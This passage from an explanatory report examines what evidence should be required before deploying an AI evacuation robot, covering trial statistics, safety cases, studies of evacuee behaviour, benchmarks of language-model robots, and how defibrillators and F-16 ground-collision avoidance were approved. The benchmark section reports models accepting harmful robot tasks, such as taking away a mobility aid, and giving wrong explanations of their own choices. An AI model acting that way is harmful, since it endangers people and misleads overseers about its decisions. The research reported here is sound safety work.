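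The kind of failure can also matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving, and that can either intervene needlessly or miss a danger. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first mistake. An assessor who records which kind of mistake it was then needs about 10 trillion further successes to regain the same confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who records only that there was a mistake. With weaker prior evidence about each kind of mistake, no number of further successes is enough. Recording only that a failure occurred can therefore make a system look much safer than the full data justify.

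### Counting lesser events

Counting events that are more common than deaths and tend to precede them also reduces the number of trials needed. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so Kalra and Paddock need only 3.9 million miles to test for them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles in the IIHS analysis, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The analysis covered 50 million miles, which was more than enough to compare crashes but far too few to compare deaths.

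This approach assumes that the ratio of deaths to lesser events is about the same with the machine as without it. This assumption could be far off for Waymo and its cars would still be less deadly than human drivers. They have 82% fewer injury crashes, so they would be equally deadly only if they had 5.6 times as many deaths per injury crash. A car with 20% fewer injury crashes would be as deadly as human drivers if that ratio were just 25% higher.

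For an evacuation robot, the obvious event to count is a wrong direction given during a drill. Counting these errors doesn't require anyone to get hurt, but someone still has to estimate how many deaths a wrong direction would cause in a real fire.

Some common events are poor measures of safety. Companies testing autonomous cars in California have to report disengagements, when the human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues warn that using disengagements to measure safety is potentially dangerous. As cars improve, drivers may come to trust them too much and fail to take over when they should, so disengagements could fall partly for that reason.

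### Choosing hard cases

Testers can also concentrate on situations where they expect the robot to struggle. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare this with testing on a random sample of real conditions and find that neither approach is always better at making a system safer.

Suppose testers divide fires into 20 kinds and have time for 300 trials. They can either choose fires at random, in proportion to how often each kind occurs, or run 15 trials of each kind. The robot has one fault, which affects only one kind of fire.

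| | Fault in a rare kind of fire | Fault in a common kind of fire |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real fires that are of this kind | 0.1% | 60% |
| Chance that the robot fails in such a fire | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that random trials reveal the fault | 14% | 84% |
| Chance that evenly divided trials reveal the fault | Over 99.9% | 14% |

Dividing the trials evenly is much better at finding the rare fault, but the common fault would cause 12 times as many failures in real fires. Finding more faults does not necessarily make a robot safer, since some faults might not cause a failure for thousands of years.

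Testers also need to weight the results from hard cases by how common those cases are to estimate how often the robot would fail in practice. If it fails in 10% of smoky fires and 0.5% of clear ones, and a fifth of fires are smoky, its overall failure rate is 2.4%. If the one-fifth figure is wrong, the overall rate will be wrong too, even if testers have covered every kind of fire on their list.

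### When the trials are not independent

Three hundred successful drills may provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials would. Suppose a developer runs 30 drills in each of ten buildings, and the robot always succeeds. If failures happen at random, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But if a wrong map causes the failures, every drill in the same building will probably have the same result, so the developer has really tested only ten maps. The developer can then be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of buildings have a wrong map. Lowering that bound to 5% would require 59 buildings, but only one drill in each.

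Any shared condition, such as the same volunteers, smoke machine or time of day, can cause the same problem. Salako and Muhammad calculate what happens when an assessor has some doubt about whether trials are independent. As successes accumulate, worst-case confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% rises at first but eventually falls toward zero, because a very long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy. More trials under the same conditions can't remove that doubt, so testers need to vary the conditions.

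### When real conditions differ from the tests

The bound applies only to the conditions that the trials represent. If half of real fires involve thick smoke, and all 299 successful drills took place in clear air, the robot could still fail every time there is smoke. Its overall failure rate could then be about 50%, even though the calculated bound was 1%. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than another, and that there was no known way to convert results from one environment to another.

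Developers can easily run thousands of trials in simulation, but they also need to test how well the simulator matches reality. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example of a car that has 17 near misses in 500 real situations, a rate of 3.4%, but only 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. They want to be 95% confident that the true rates differ by less than two percentage points. The simulator fails this test because the observed gap of 1.15 points is too large to give that confidence. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and passes, so they can use it for 50,000 more runs.

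This check works because near misses are common. If failures occurred in one of every 10,000 situations, the 500 real situations would probably include none. A simulator that left out the cause of those failures would also show none, so its results would match the real ones despite the omission.

### When the software changes

Strictly speaking, a robot with a new version of its software is a new robot. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the system. The only way they see to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

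A record of steady improvement does not show that a robot is safe enough. Zhao and colleagues applied several statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports and forecast the next disengagement reasonably well. But they say such models cannot show that a system meets a strict safety requirement, because the forecast would not change until the next failure, even if the latest update had made the car much more dangerous.

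Frequent updates can therefore prevent a developer from ever demonstrating a low failure rate. If it releases a version every month and runs 100 drills on each, it can never show just by counting successful drills that the current version fails less than about 3% of the time. It could run more drills, release fewer versions, or argue that the old results still apply. Salako and Muhammad cite extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that carry evidence over from one version to the next, but these require separate grounds for believing that the update did not make the system worse.

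Restarting the count can also discourage repairs. Suppose a developer plans 473 trials with at most one failure allowed, and the robot fails in trial 200. If the developer leaves the fault alone, it needs 273 more successes. If it fixes the fault and starts again, it needs 299, so the repair adds only 26 trials. But if the failure comes in trial 450, the developer needs only 23 more successes without the repair and still needs 299 with it. A regulator that looked only at the count would reward the developer for deploying a robot with a known fault.

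## What evidence besides trial counts should the developer bring?

A trial count shows how often a robot failed under test conditions, but not whether those conditions match the building where the robot will work, what the robot would do if a part broke, or whether frightened people would understand its directions. Developers of nuclear and rail equipment often answer such questions in a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the equipment is safe. Waymo makes this kind of argument for its cars. A safety case applies only to a stated use in stated conditions.

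### Building a safety case for an evacuation robot

Suppose a developer wants to install a guide robot on the third floor of an office building. Writing the safety case would take six steps:

1. State the claim. In a fire on this floor, for example, the robot directs people to a usable exit at least 99% of the time.
2. Set the conditions of use. The case might cover only this floor, with up to 200 people on it, and only while the owner keeps the exit signs and fire wardens.
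3. List the hazards, meaning anything that could make the claim false or hurt someone in another way. The list should include times when there is no fire, since a robot that cleans floors all day could have a flat battery when the alarm sounds.
4. Choose a mitigation for each hazard, which makes it less likely or less harmful.
5. Gather evidence that each mitigation works.
6. Record the remaining doubts, and explain why the robot is safe enough despite them.

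Four rows of the resulting table might look like this:

| Hazard | Mitigation | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map shows an exit that builders have closed | Sensors on exit doors, and a map check after any building work | Testers close exits without warning and count how often the robot still uses them | A door may open onto a blocked yard |
| Smoke fills the stairway | Smoke detectors in the stairway tell the robot to use another route | Trials with artificial smoke, and maintenance records for the detectors | Real smoke is hot and may affect the sensors differently |
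| An evacuee doesn't speak the robot's language | Arrows, arm gestures and recorded messages in several languages | People with different languages, eyesight and hearing follow the directions from a distance while an alarm sounds | Stress may make the signals harder to understand |
| The robot gets stuck in a doorway | Wheels that unlock when the power fails, so that one person can push the robot aside | Testers cut the power in every doorway and time how long people take to clear it | A crowd may press against the robot, or the first person to reach it may use a wheelchair |

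If the evidence is good enough, the developer could use this table to support a claim about how often harm occurs, but not a claim that the robot "will do no harm", because every row ends with a doubt.

The evidence also has to show that mitigations don't fail together. Suppose the map is wrong in 5% of fires and the door sensors catch 90% of those errors. The robot would then use a closed exit in 0.5% of fires, which is within the claimed limit of 1%. But the builders who close an exit may also disconnect its sensor. If they do so half the time, the rate rises to 2.75%, and the claim is false even though the map checks and the sensors performed as well as expected in separate tests.

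Mitigations can also create hazards. Repeating a message in four languages helps visitors, but some people may stand and listen to all of it. A robot with unlocked wheels is easier to push out of a doorway, but it might roll down a ramp.

### A robot in a nuclear pond

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes a safety case for a hypothetical autonomous robot that surveys a deep pond of spent nuclear fuel. Parts of the case are placeholders for documents that only a real robot would have, but the UK's nuclear regulator and Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large nuclear site in England, commented on the case.

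The developer first has to compare the robot with other ways of doing the job. British law also requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every reasonable safety measure. For an evacuation robot, the equivalent would be comparing it with better signs or more fire wardens. Wagner's principle doesn't require this comparison, but a harmless robot could still be a poor use of a safety budget.

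The pond case then focuses on one hazard, a collision with the pond's structure or contents. The simplest protection is a ring of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it trips a switch that cuts the power to the propellers. Engineers can estimate how reliably this works without understanding the AI that steers the robot. But the whiskers can only stop the robot, even when turning away would be better. And if they trip too often, the parts wear out and operators may ignore or disable them.

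The alternative is to let the robot steer away. An image classifier and a separate sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, both check for obstacles. If either detects one, a program with explicit rules decides how the robot reacts. Engineers can check the rules mathematically, but Anderson and Dennis consider it infeasible at present to make a safety claim about the image classifier, so the safety case relies on the other sensor. They are reasonably certain that developers could use the whiskers now, while the rule-based approach still needs better programming tools. They conclude that autonomy need not prevent deployment, but that a gap remains where safety depends on the autonomy itself.

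An evacuation robot falls largely into that gap. Simple devices could prevent some of the harm it might do. For example, a bumper could stop it before it crushes somebody's foot. But the robot's main job is choosing the right exit, and no such device can detect a wrong choice. Stopping is also less safe in a corridor than in a pond, because the robot may block people's way or leave them in smoke.

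A developer could rely less on trial counts by giving the robot fewer choices. Suppose a robot stands at a junction and points to one of two approved exits, following fixed rules that depend on ten smoke detectors. If each detector reports either smoke or no smoke, there are 1,024 combinations, and engineers can check the robot's choice for every one. They would still need evidence that the detectors work. A robot that finds its own way using a camera and a learned model faces too many situations to list, so its developer needs much more evidence of other kinds.

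### Standards and what regulators expect

Several documents set out what a developer should consider:

- UL 4600, whose third edition came out in 2023, covers safety cases for autonomous products, including driverless cars. Koopman helped to draft it. It has long lists of hazards and pitfalls, but sets no pass mark for safety.
- SACE, which the University of York published in 2022, is guidance on the safety of a whole autonomous system in its surroundings, including what happens when it leaves the conditions its designers planned for.
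- AMLAS, which York published in 2021, covers the parts of a system that use machine learning, from the safety requirements and training data to the installed model.
- ISO 13482, from 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, such as those that carry people or fetch things. It includes hazards from wrong autonomous decisions as well as from batteries and collisions. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots more widely.

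None of these deals specifically with leading people out of a burning building. Following them would show that the developer had worked carefully, but the robot could still direct people to the wrong stairs.

Regulators' expectations are broadly similar across industries. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, summarise a 2024 workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, which cover areas including workplace safety, rail, shipping and aviation. The evidence that participants wanted included:

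- results from both simulated and physical tests, with trials in restricted areas before wider use
- an account of how the robot behaves when something fails, as well as in normal operation
- an explicit list of assumptions about the robot and its surroundings
- proof that a human operator can intervene when necessary
- proof that the safety systems are independent of the AI.

They also warned about using robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits. Wagner suggested that evacuation robots could clean floors between emergencies. The warning applies if a developer makes such a robot by adding evacuation guidance to an existing cleaning robot, because the original safety tests would probably have assumed an uncrowded corridor with clear air.

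*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of an industry panel, recommends treating readiness for deployment as a separate milestone from a working prototype. In one of its examples, a model trained on high-resolution simulated images fails because the real robot has a cheaper camera. A safety case should therefore describe the exact hardware and software that the owner will receive.

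### Evidence about how people behave

Part of the evidence has to concern evacuees, because even a perfect route helps nobody if people don't follow it. Developers have several ways to study this:

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Announced drill | Whether the robot works in the building, whether people can see and understand it, and where queues form | How people act when they are afraid or confused |
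| Unannounced drill | How long people take to react, and whether they follow without preparation | How they would act if they saw smoke |
| Virtual reality | Responses to dangers and robot errors that are too risky to stage | The effects of heat, exertion, breathing smoke and real fear |
| Staged emergency | Choices by people who may believe they are in danger | Whether they believed it, and how people too vulnerable to take part would behave |

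Drills are good evidence about physical matters. If a robot blocks a doorway in a drill, it will block the same doorway in a fire. Drills are much weaker evidence about how many people will follow the robot in a real fire. They could underestimate the number, because fear might make people follow anything that looks official, or overestimate it, because fear might send people straight to the door they know.

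The safety case should hold whether many or few people follow the robot's directions, since wrong directions matter most when many people follow them and delays matter most when few do.

Wagner explains why it is hard for researchers to stage convincing emergencies. People have a fight-or-flight response only when they believe they may be in danger, but that belief may also make them panic and get hurt. An ethics board has to approve the experiment, and the precautions that make it safer also tend to make it less convincing. Boards may also require researchers to exclude people with asthma or heart disease, who could be among those who most need help in a real fire.

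The need for secrecy also limits how many people can be tested. Word of a fake emergency spreads quickly around a university, so Wagner recommends finishing the experiment within a few days and nights. Testing one volunteer every half-hour for three six-hour evenings would cover only 36 people.

Wagner hopes virtual reality will provide a middle ground. Researchers could test many situations in simulation or virtual reality, then confirm the most important results in a few realistic physical experiments. His group's attempts to confirm simulated results physically have had mixed success, so a developer who relies on virtual evidence needs to show that it predicts how people behave with the particular robot. Recording where people walk is also better than asking them afterwards, because his group found the two often conflict.

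### Trials in real emergencies

Only a real emergency shows for certain how people respond to real danger. Researchers normally need each participant's informed consent, which they can't obtain in the middle of a fire. Emergency medicine has the same problem with patients who are unconscious. Since 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed an exception from informed consent for emergency research, under strict conditions:

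- The patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- The patients cannot consent because of their medical condition, and treatment has to start before researchers can get consent from someone entitled to give it for them.
- Researchers have no reasonable way to identify the patients in advance.
- Patients may benefit directly, and animal studies and other earlier evidence support this.
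- The trial would be impracticable without the exception.
- Researchers consult the communities where the trial will take place, and publicise it before it starts and after it ends.
- An ethics board approves the trial, and an independent committee monitors the results.

Researchers must also try to reach a relative or legal representative in time, if they can, and give that person a chance to refuse.

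The Public Access Defibrillation Trial, published in 2004, used this exception. Researchers trained volunteers in resuscitation at 993 North American sites, such as shopping centres and apartment complexes, and randomly chose some of the sites to have defibrillators as well. At those sites, 30 of 128 people whose hearts had stopped survived, compared with 15 of 107 at the others.

Evacuation researchers could similarly assign robots to randomly chosen buildings, but the trial would take much longer. If each building has a fire every 50 years, 993 buildings would have about 20 fires a year, and it would take almost 12 years to observe as many fires as the defibrillator trial observed cardiac arrests. Deaths would be even rarer, so researchers would have to rely mainly on evacuation times and wrong directions.

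As written, the exception would not fit such a trial. Most evacuees are conscious and healthy, so no medical condition prevents them from consenting. Researchers could also ask tenants and office workers for consent in advance, though not most visitors. A separate rule for evacuation trials could keep public consultation, independent monitoring and the right to refuse, although refusing a robot's guidance may be hard in practice.

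The requirement for earlier evidence of benefit matters most here. The exception lets researchers test a promising treatment on people who can't consent, but only after laboratory testing. A similar rule for robots would be compatible with Wagner's demand, since a supervised trial with an end date is not deployment.

### Robots run by language and vision models

Language and vision models could let a robot understand speech and interpret rooms it has never seen. They also make a safety case harder to write, because small changes in wording can change what the robot does.

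*Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models a written description of a fire and asked which of four directions to take. In the harder version, the person escaping also mentioned important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model.

| Model | Failures in the plain version | Failures when the prompt mentioned the thesis |
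|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 54% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash directed the person to the thesis materials in 32 runs, and once to a server room that appeared only among the possible answers. It also did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model it replaced, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade preserves safe behaviour.

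GPT-5's perfect score is encouraging, but with 100 successes, its failure rate on that prompt could still be as high as 3%. Every run also used the same prompt, so the results don't show what would happen if the person mentioned a missing child or a pet instead.

A developer also has to test for dangers that a command doesn't mention. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 older models often refused openly harmful commands but missed hazards in ordinary ones, such as toasting a sandwich still in its flammable wrapper. The best model produced complete plans that were safe and workable only 44.7% of the time.

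Newer models do much better at some parts of the job. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on steering a robot through 16 simulated buildings during an evacuation alarm. The robot had to check every room for people and choose the safest place to gather. When a program kept the robot's notes, Gemini 4 Argon entered 98% of rooms on average. In the same setup, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each stopped early in 74% of runs, leaving rooms unchecked with time remaining. When these two models had to rely on their own record of the search, they stopped early in only 21% and 10% of runs, respectively. How the developer stores notes can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

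For these three models, dense smoke reduced the share of objects the robot saw by an average of 39 percentage points. Strong darkness had a smaller effect on that share, but the models correctly recorded much less of what the robot did see. A developer who tested only in clear, well-lit rooms would miss both problems.

Room names also influenced the models. The researchers swapped the chosen room's name with another room's and changed nothing else. The three models then switched to the room that now had the original name in 22% of runs, compared with 5% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Gemini 4 Argon was the only one of the eleven models that showed no such effect. In a real building, an outdated label on a floor plan could have the same influence.

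Between 23% and 40% of the factual claims the models made when explaining their choices were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon explored best but gave the least accurate explanations. A safety case should therefore not treat a robot's account of its own decision as evidence that the decision was sound.

La Malfa and colleagues turned reasoning off for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon, so the results may understate what these models can do. But more reasoning takes time, and delay in a real fire can increase the danger. The hazards in their simulated buildings also did not move.

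*FireGround* (Zu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with simulated house fires that can keep spreading while a model computes its next action. Robots have to put out fires and lead people to safety, and people's health declines the longer they stay near the flames. In several settings, models did worse when they relied on camera images than when the simulator gave them a list of nearby objects and people. Exploring more of the house did not reliably lead to better results. A developer should therefore test a robot using its own cameras, in conditions that keep changing while it computes what to do.

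### Best-case and consistent performance

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or working out where an arrow points. Each question came in four similar versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered all four versions correctly four times each.

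If a model got each answer right 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. A robot with this pattern would misread the same few signs repeatedly and read the rest reliably. Such errors endanger people who depend on those signs, but testers can find them by trying every sign in the building several times.

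Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all models, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. These figures don't predict how often a robot would fail, since Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. The comparison with human guides could therefore favour the robot, if it is equally good at reading signs through smoke.

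### Should one dangerous failure disqualify a robot?

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) count a robot system as unsafe if they can find a single prompt that makes it fail dangerously. They asked four chatbots, in the versions available in December 2023, whether a robot should carry out various harmful tasks. All four failed, accepting between one task (Microsoft's Copilot) and ten (HuggingChat), and all accepted taking a mobility aid away from its user. An evacuation robot that moved a wheelchair to clear a corridor could leave the wheelchair's user unable to escape.

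A strict version of this rule would exclude every imperfect system, including robots that would save many lives. It would also make the result depend on how many prompts the auditors test. A model that responds dangerously to one prompt in 10,000 would almost certainly pass an audit of 31 prompts and almost certainly fail an audit of 50,000. If developers ran their own audits, they could pass by testing fewer prompts.

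The rule makes more sense as a reason to stop and investigate. Azeem and colleagues compare it to early test flights, where the failure of a critical part should ground an aircraft until engineers have corrected the flaw and tested thoroughly. They also say that a model with no failures would not necessarily be safe. An investigation may allow the developer to remove the fault, or to measure how often it occurs and show that the robot still does more good than harm.

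### When developers choose their own evidence

A developer who writes a safety case usually believes the robot is safe, and may notice supporting evidence more readily than contrary evidence. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases encourage this confirmation bias, because the people who write them try to show that a system is safe instead of looking for ways it is unsafe.

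In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and an independent adviser, QinetiQ, had not checked the work properly.

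Selective reporting can mislead even when every reported result is true. Suppose people understand a robot's directions 80% of the time, and its developer runs ten studies with 20 people each. There is about an even chance that at least one study will find a rate of 95% or higher. A safety case that included only that study would overstate how well people understand the robot.

Independent review can correct much of this if reviewers do more than read the finished document. Anderson and Dennis explain that in the British nuclear industry, a developer has to show that it built the system well, and the final software and testing programme must also be checked independently. For an evacuation robot, reviewers could require the developer to register every planned trial in advance and hand over all the results. They could also run surprise tests, choosing which exits to close and in which doorways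 to cut the power.

The Nimrod case shows that an independent adviser who doesn't look closely is not enough. Reviewers are more likely to object if the developer can't dismiss them or withhold payment for an unfavourable report. It would also help to give one reviewer the job of trying to prove that the robot is unsafe.

Thorough review delays good robots as well as bad ones. Participants in the British workshop wanted developers to provide more evidence for robots with more complex functions. A robot that points to one of two exits under fixed rules might need a few weeks of checking. One that uses a vision model to lead crowds through smoke would need far more, and every update to the model could require repeating part of the review.

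## What happened when emergency machines had to pass approval first?

Defibrillators, a ground-collision system for fighter aircraft and an automatic landing system for light aircraft all had to pass some form of approval, and so far they have mostly worked. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software also passed but later contributed to 346 deaths.

### Defibrillators

For decades, a US manufacturer could sell a new automated external defibrillator by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This route is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law. Premarket approval is stricter because the maker must supply enough scientific evidence to give reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective.

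The two routes also differ in how closely the FDA checks factories and later changes. Under clearance by similarity, the FDA generally did not inspect the factory before clearing a device. After clearance, the maker had to report a change only if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, whereas the maker of an approved device needs the FDA's agreement for any change that affects either. According to the FDA's order in the Federal Register (2015), makers had not been required to report many of the changes that later led to recalls.

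By early 2015, the FDA knew of about 72,000 reports of defibrillator failures since 2005, along with 111 recalls affecting more than two million devices, according to RAPS's *High failure rate for AEDs prompts FDA change*. Two years earlier, it had counted about 45,000 reports and 88 recalls. Many of the problems came from design and manufacturing, such as poor control over parts from suppliers. The FDA therefore ordered makers to obtain premarket approval.

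The 72,000 reports are not a count of deaths, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the FDA admitted that it usually didn't know how many devices were in circulation and believed that many failures went unreported. Two of the public comments on the order said that most reports came from self-tests. For example, a defibrillator hanging on the wall generates a report when it detects a flat battery, even though the owner can replace the battery before anyone needs a shock. The FDA replied that some of these faults revealed serious quality problems, and that it had studied the reports to find such problems, not to calculate a failure rate.

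Many commenters objected that defibrillators had already proved safe and effective. They argued that more people were surviving cardiac arrest largely because the devices had become common, and that requiring approval would raise prices, slow innovation and make defibrillators harder to get. The FDA agreed that many existing models worked, but thought the lighter route gave it too little control over design and manufacturing. It expected supply to keep up with demand because many makers already had the data needed for approval or could reasonably get it.

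The FDA also gave manufacturers time. It set out the dates in a webinar (FDA, 2015) and later extended the deadline for accessories by two years because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Product | Deadline to apply for approval | Sales in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model whose maker announced by May 2015 that it would apply | August 2016 | Allowed until the FDA refused approval |
| Existing model whose maker made no announcement | None | Had to stop in May 2015 |
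| Existing batteries, pads and other necessary accessories | February 2020, later February 2022 | Allowed until the FDA refused approval |
| New model | Before going on sale | Not allowed |

The order therefore required a full demonstration only for new models. That was reasonable, because taking working defibrillators off the market would have left some people unable to get a shock. FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* still advises owners to keep an unapproved device available until they have an approved one.

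### What one defibrillator maker had to show

The FDA approved Philips' HeartStart FR3 in May 2020, nine years after it went on sale. Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*, which reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence, describes several kinds of test:

- In the laboratory, the device had to survive a one-metre drop and a load of 1,100 pounds. Its shock circuit had to complete 2,500 cycles of charging and discharging.
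- Philips tested the software on recorded heart rhythms. It correctly called for a shock in 98.7% of 300 recordings of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the most clear-cut of the rhythms that need one. It never called for a shock in 300 recordings of normal rhythm.
- In a usability study, 89 people treated simulated patients, and all of them delivered a shock without hurting anyone.
- The FDA inspected the factories and found that they followed its quality rules.

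The software did worse on less clear-cut recordings. When the fibrillation was weak or slow, it advised a shock in 52 of the 97 cases where most of the reviewing doctors would have given one. For one group of fast rhythms, it did so in only 13 of 55, but the doctors disagreed about 71% of the recordings in that group. The FDA approved the system even though it had measured evidence that the system was imperfect.

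Most of the clinical evidence was old. In a European trial from the 1990s, an earlier Philips model with the same type of shock stopped fibrillation in 53 of 54 patients, compared with 42 of 61 treated with other defibrillators. The trial found no difference in how many patients survived to leave hospital. Philips did not have to run a new trial on people in cardiac arrest, which supports the FDA's prediction that makers would already have much of the data.

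The usability study recorded 89 successes and no failures, but this result is less conclusive than it looks. The true failure rate could still be about 3%, and the FR3 is meant for trained responders rather than frightened passers-by.

### Supply and reliability after the order

The first approvals came in January 2017, and seven manufacturers now have approved models. One of them, Avive, got its first approval in October 2022, so the stricter route has not kept out every new company. But some makers never applied, and in 2019 the FDA reminded them that they could no longer sell their defibrillators.

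Separately, the FDA warned in 2013 that several Philips defibrillator models might fail to deliver a shock. In November 2017, a court agreement announced by the FDA stopped Philips from making or distributing most of its defibrillators at two US plants until the plants met the agency's rules. Philips (2020) reported that the FDA had lifted the ban in April 2020. The FDA had therefore kept a major supplier partly out of the market for more than two years because of how it made its products.

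Defibrillators did become scarce in 2022. The FDA put them on its shortage list that July, citing rising demand and a worldwide semiconductor shortage (Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation, 2022). Medical Design Sourcing's *FDA expects longer AED shortage, reports plans for Abbott HeartMate II discontinuation* says the agency first expected the shortage to last through 2022, and later through summer 2024. According to Medtec China's *FDA updates device shortage list and permanent discontinuance list*, the FDA has since taken defibrillators off the list, and some makers had stopped producing them.

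The approval rule may have contributed to the shortage, which began five months after the final deadline for accessories. Makers would normally have needed the FDA's agreement to replace a scarce chip with a different one. In 2013, commenters had warned about this kind of change. But the shortage came seven years after the order, and chips were scarce in many industries, so the timing is weak evidence against the rule.

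It is also hard to tell whether defibrillators have become more reliable. FDA's *TPLC* database page on non-wearable defibrillators gives figures from 2021 to mid-2026.

| | 2005–2014 | 2021 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure reports per year | About 7,200 | About 14,700 (2021–2025) |
| Recalls per year | About 11 | Fewer than 5 |

Reports have doubled while recalls have more than halved. Reports could have increased because the devices are worse, because there are more of them, or because people report problems more diligently. Recalls are a somewhat better measure because someone has investigated the problem, although a single recall can cover anything from a few devices to a million. None of the 25 recent recalls was in the most serious category. More than 90% of the recent reports list no patient symptoms, and the most common problem is a failed self-test. There are also 3,360 reports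 of a failure to deliver a shock.

Even full approval misses many faults. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that manufacturers had recalled 35.2% of the high-risk medical devices studied by July 2025. Half of the recalls came within 2.6 years of approval. About 72% of the recalls had causes that existed before approval, such as the design.

Approval also can't ensure that anyone maintains a device after it is installed. *Trends in maintenance status and usability of public automated external defibrillators* points out that experts regularly check the defibrillators in hospitals and ambulances, while public ones may get little attention because people seldom use them. An evacuation robot would have the same problem, and someone would have to update its map as well as check its battery.

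### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or distracted, or have passed out during a hard turn. A pilot who passes out can be unconscious for about 28 seconds, and a warning can't help during that time. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and pulls the aircraft up. The US Air Force began using it on the F-16 in November 2014, after about three decades of development.

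FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which is part of an effort to build open-source versions for other aircraft, gives the system's main requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make flying less safe.
2. Do not interfere. It must not take over unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

Preventing crashes is the system's purpose but its lowest priority. If a sensor may be faulty, or it isn't clear that the aircraft is in danger, the system does nothing, even though this means it will sometimes fail to prevent a crash.

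In ground collision avoidance, "do no harm" has a narrower meaning than in Wagner's principle. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) explain that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and that the pilot must be able to intervene. Engineers can test each of these requirements, unlike a promise that a machine will never hurt anyone.

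FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes how the open-source version determines when to act:

1. It constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an escape began now, using its speed, bank angle, weight and the wind, among other things.
2. It looks up the highest ground near each point on that path in a stored terrain map. The less certain the aircraft's future position, the wider the area it checks.
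3. It adds a safety margin of a couple of hundred feet to allow for errors in the map, the position and the prediction, and for the time the calculation takes.
4. If the escape path would dip below that height, it marks the escape as no longer safe.
5. Before taking over, it checks for faults and for signs that the pilot is landing. If it finds either, it does not act.

The F-16's only escape is to roll level and climb. Slower aircraft climb less well but can turn more tightly, so the open-source version also considers climbing turns to the left and right. It waits until all three escapes are unsafe by this test, then flies the one that remained safe the longest, which is still possible because of the safety margin.

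Waiting until the last possible moment greatly reduces unnecessary interventions, because a pilot flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up by then. One who hasn't probably needs help. Acting earlier would catch a few more emergencies, but it would also interrupt many pilots in full control, and some would switch the system off. If a system could prevent 98% of crashes but a fifth of pilots had turned it off, it would prevent only about 78%. A system that intervened later and could prevent only 90% would save more people if everyone left it on.

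Doing nothing is a good default for the F-16's system because it leaves the pilot no worse off than in an aircraft without the system, unless the pilot has come to rely on it. This default suits an evacuation robot less well, because a robot that stops in a corridor can block people's way. To apply the F-16's rule to the robot, designers would have to make it move out of the way and tell people to follow the exit signs.

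### The F-16's record and the move to civil aircraft

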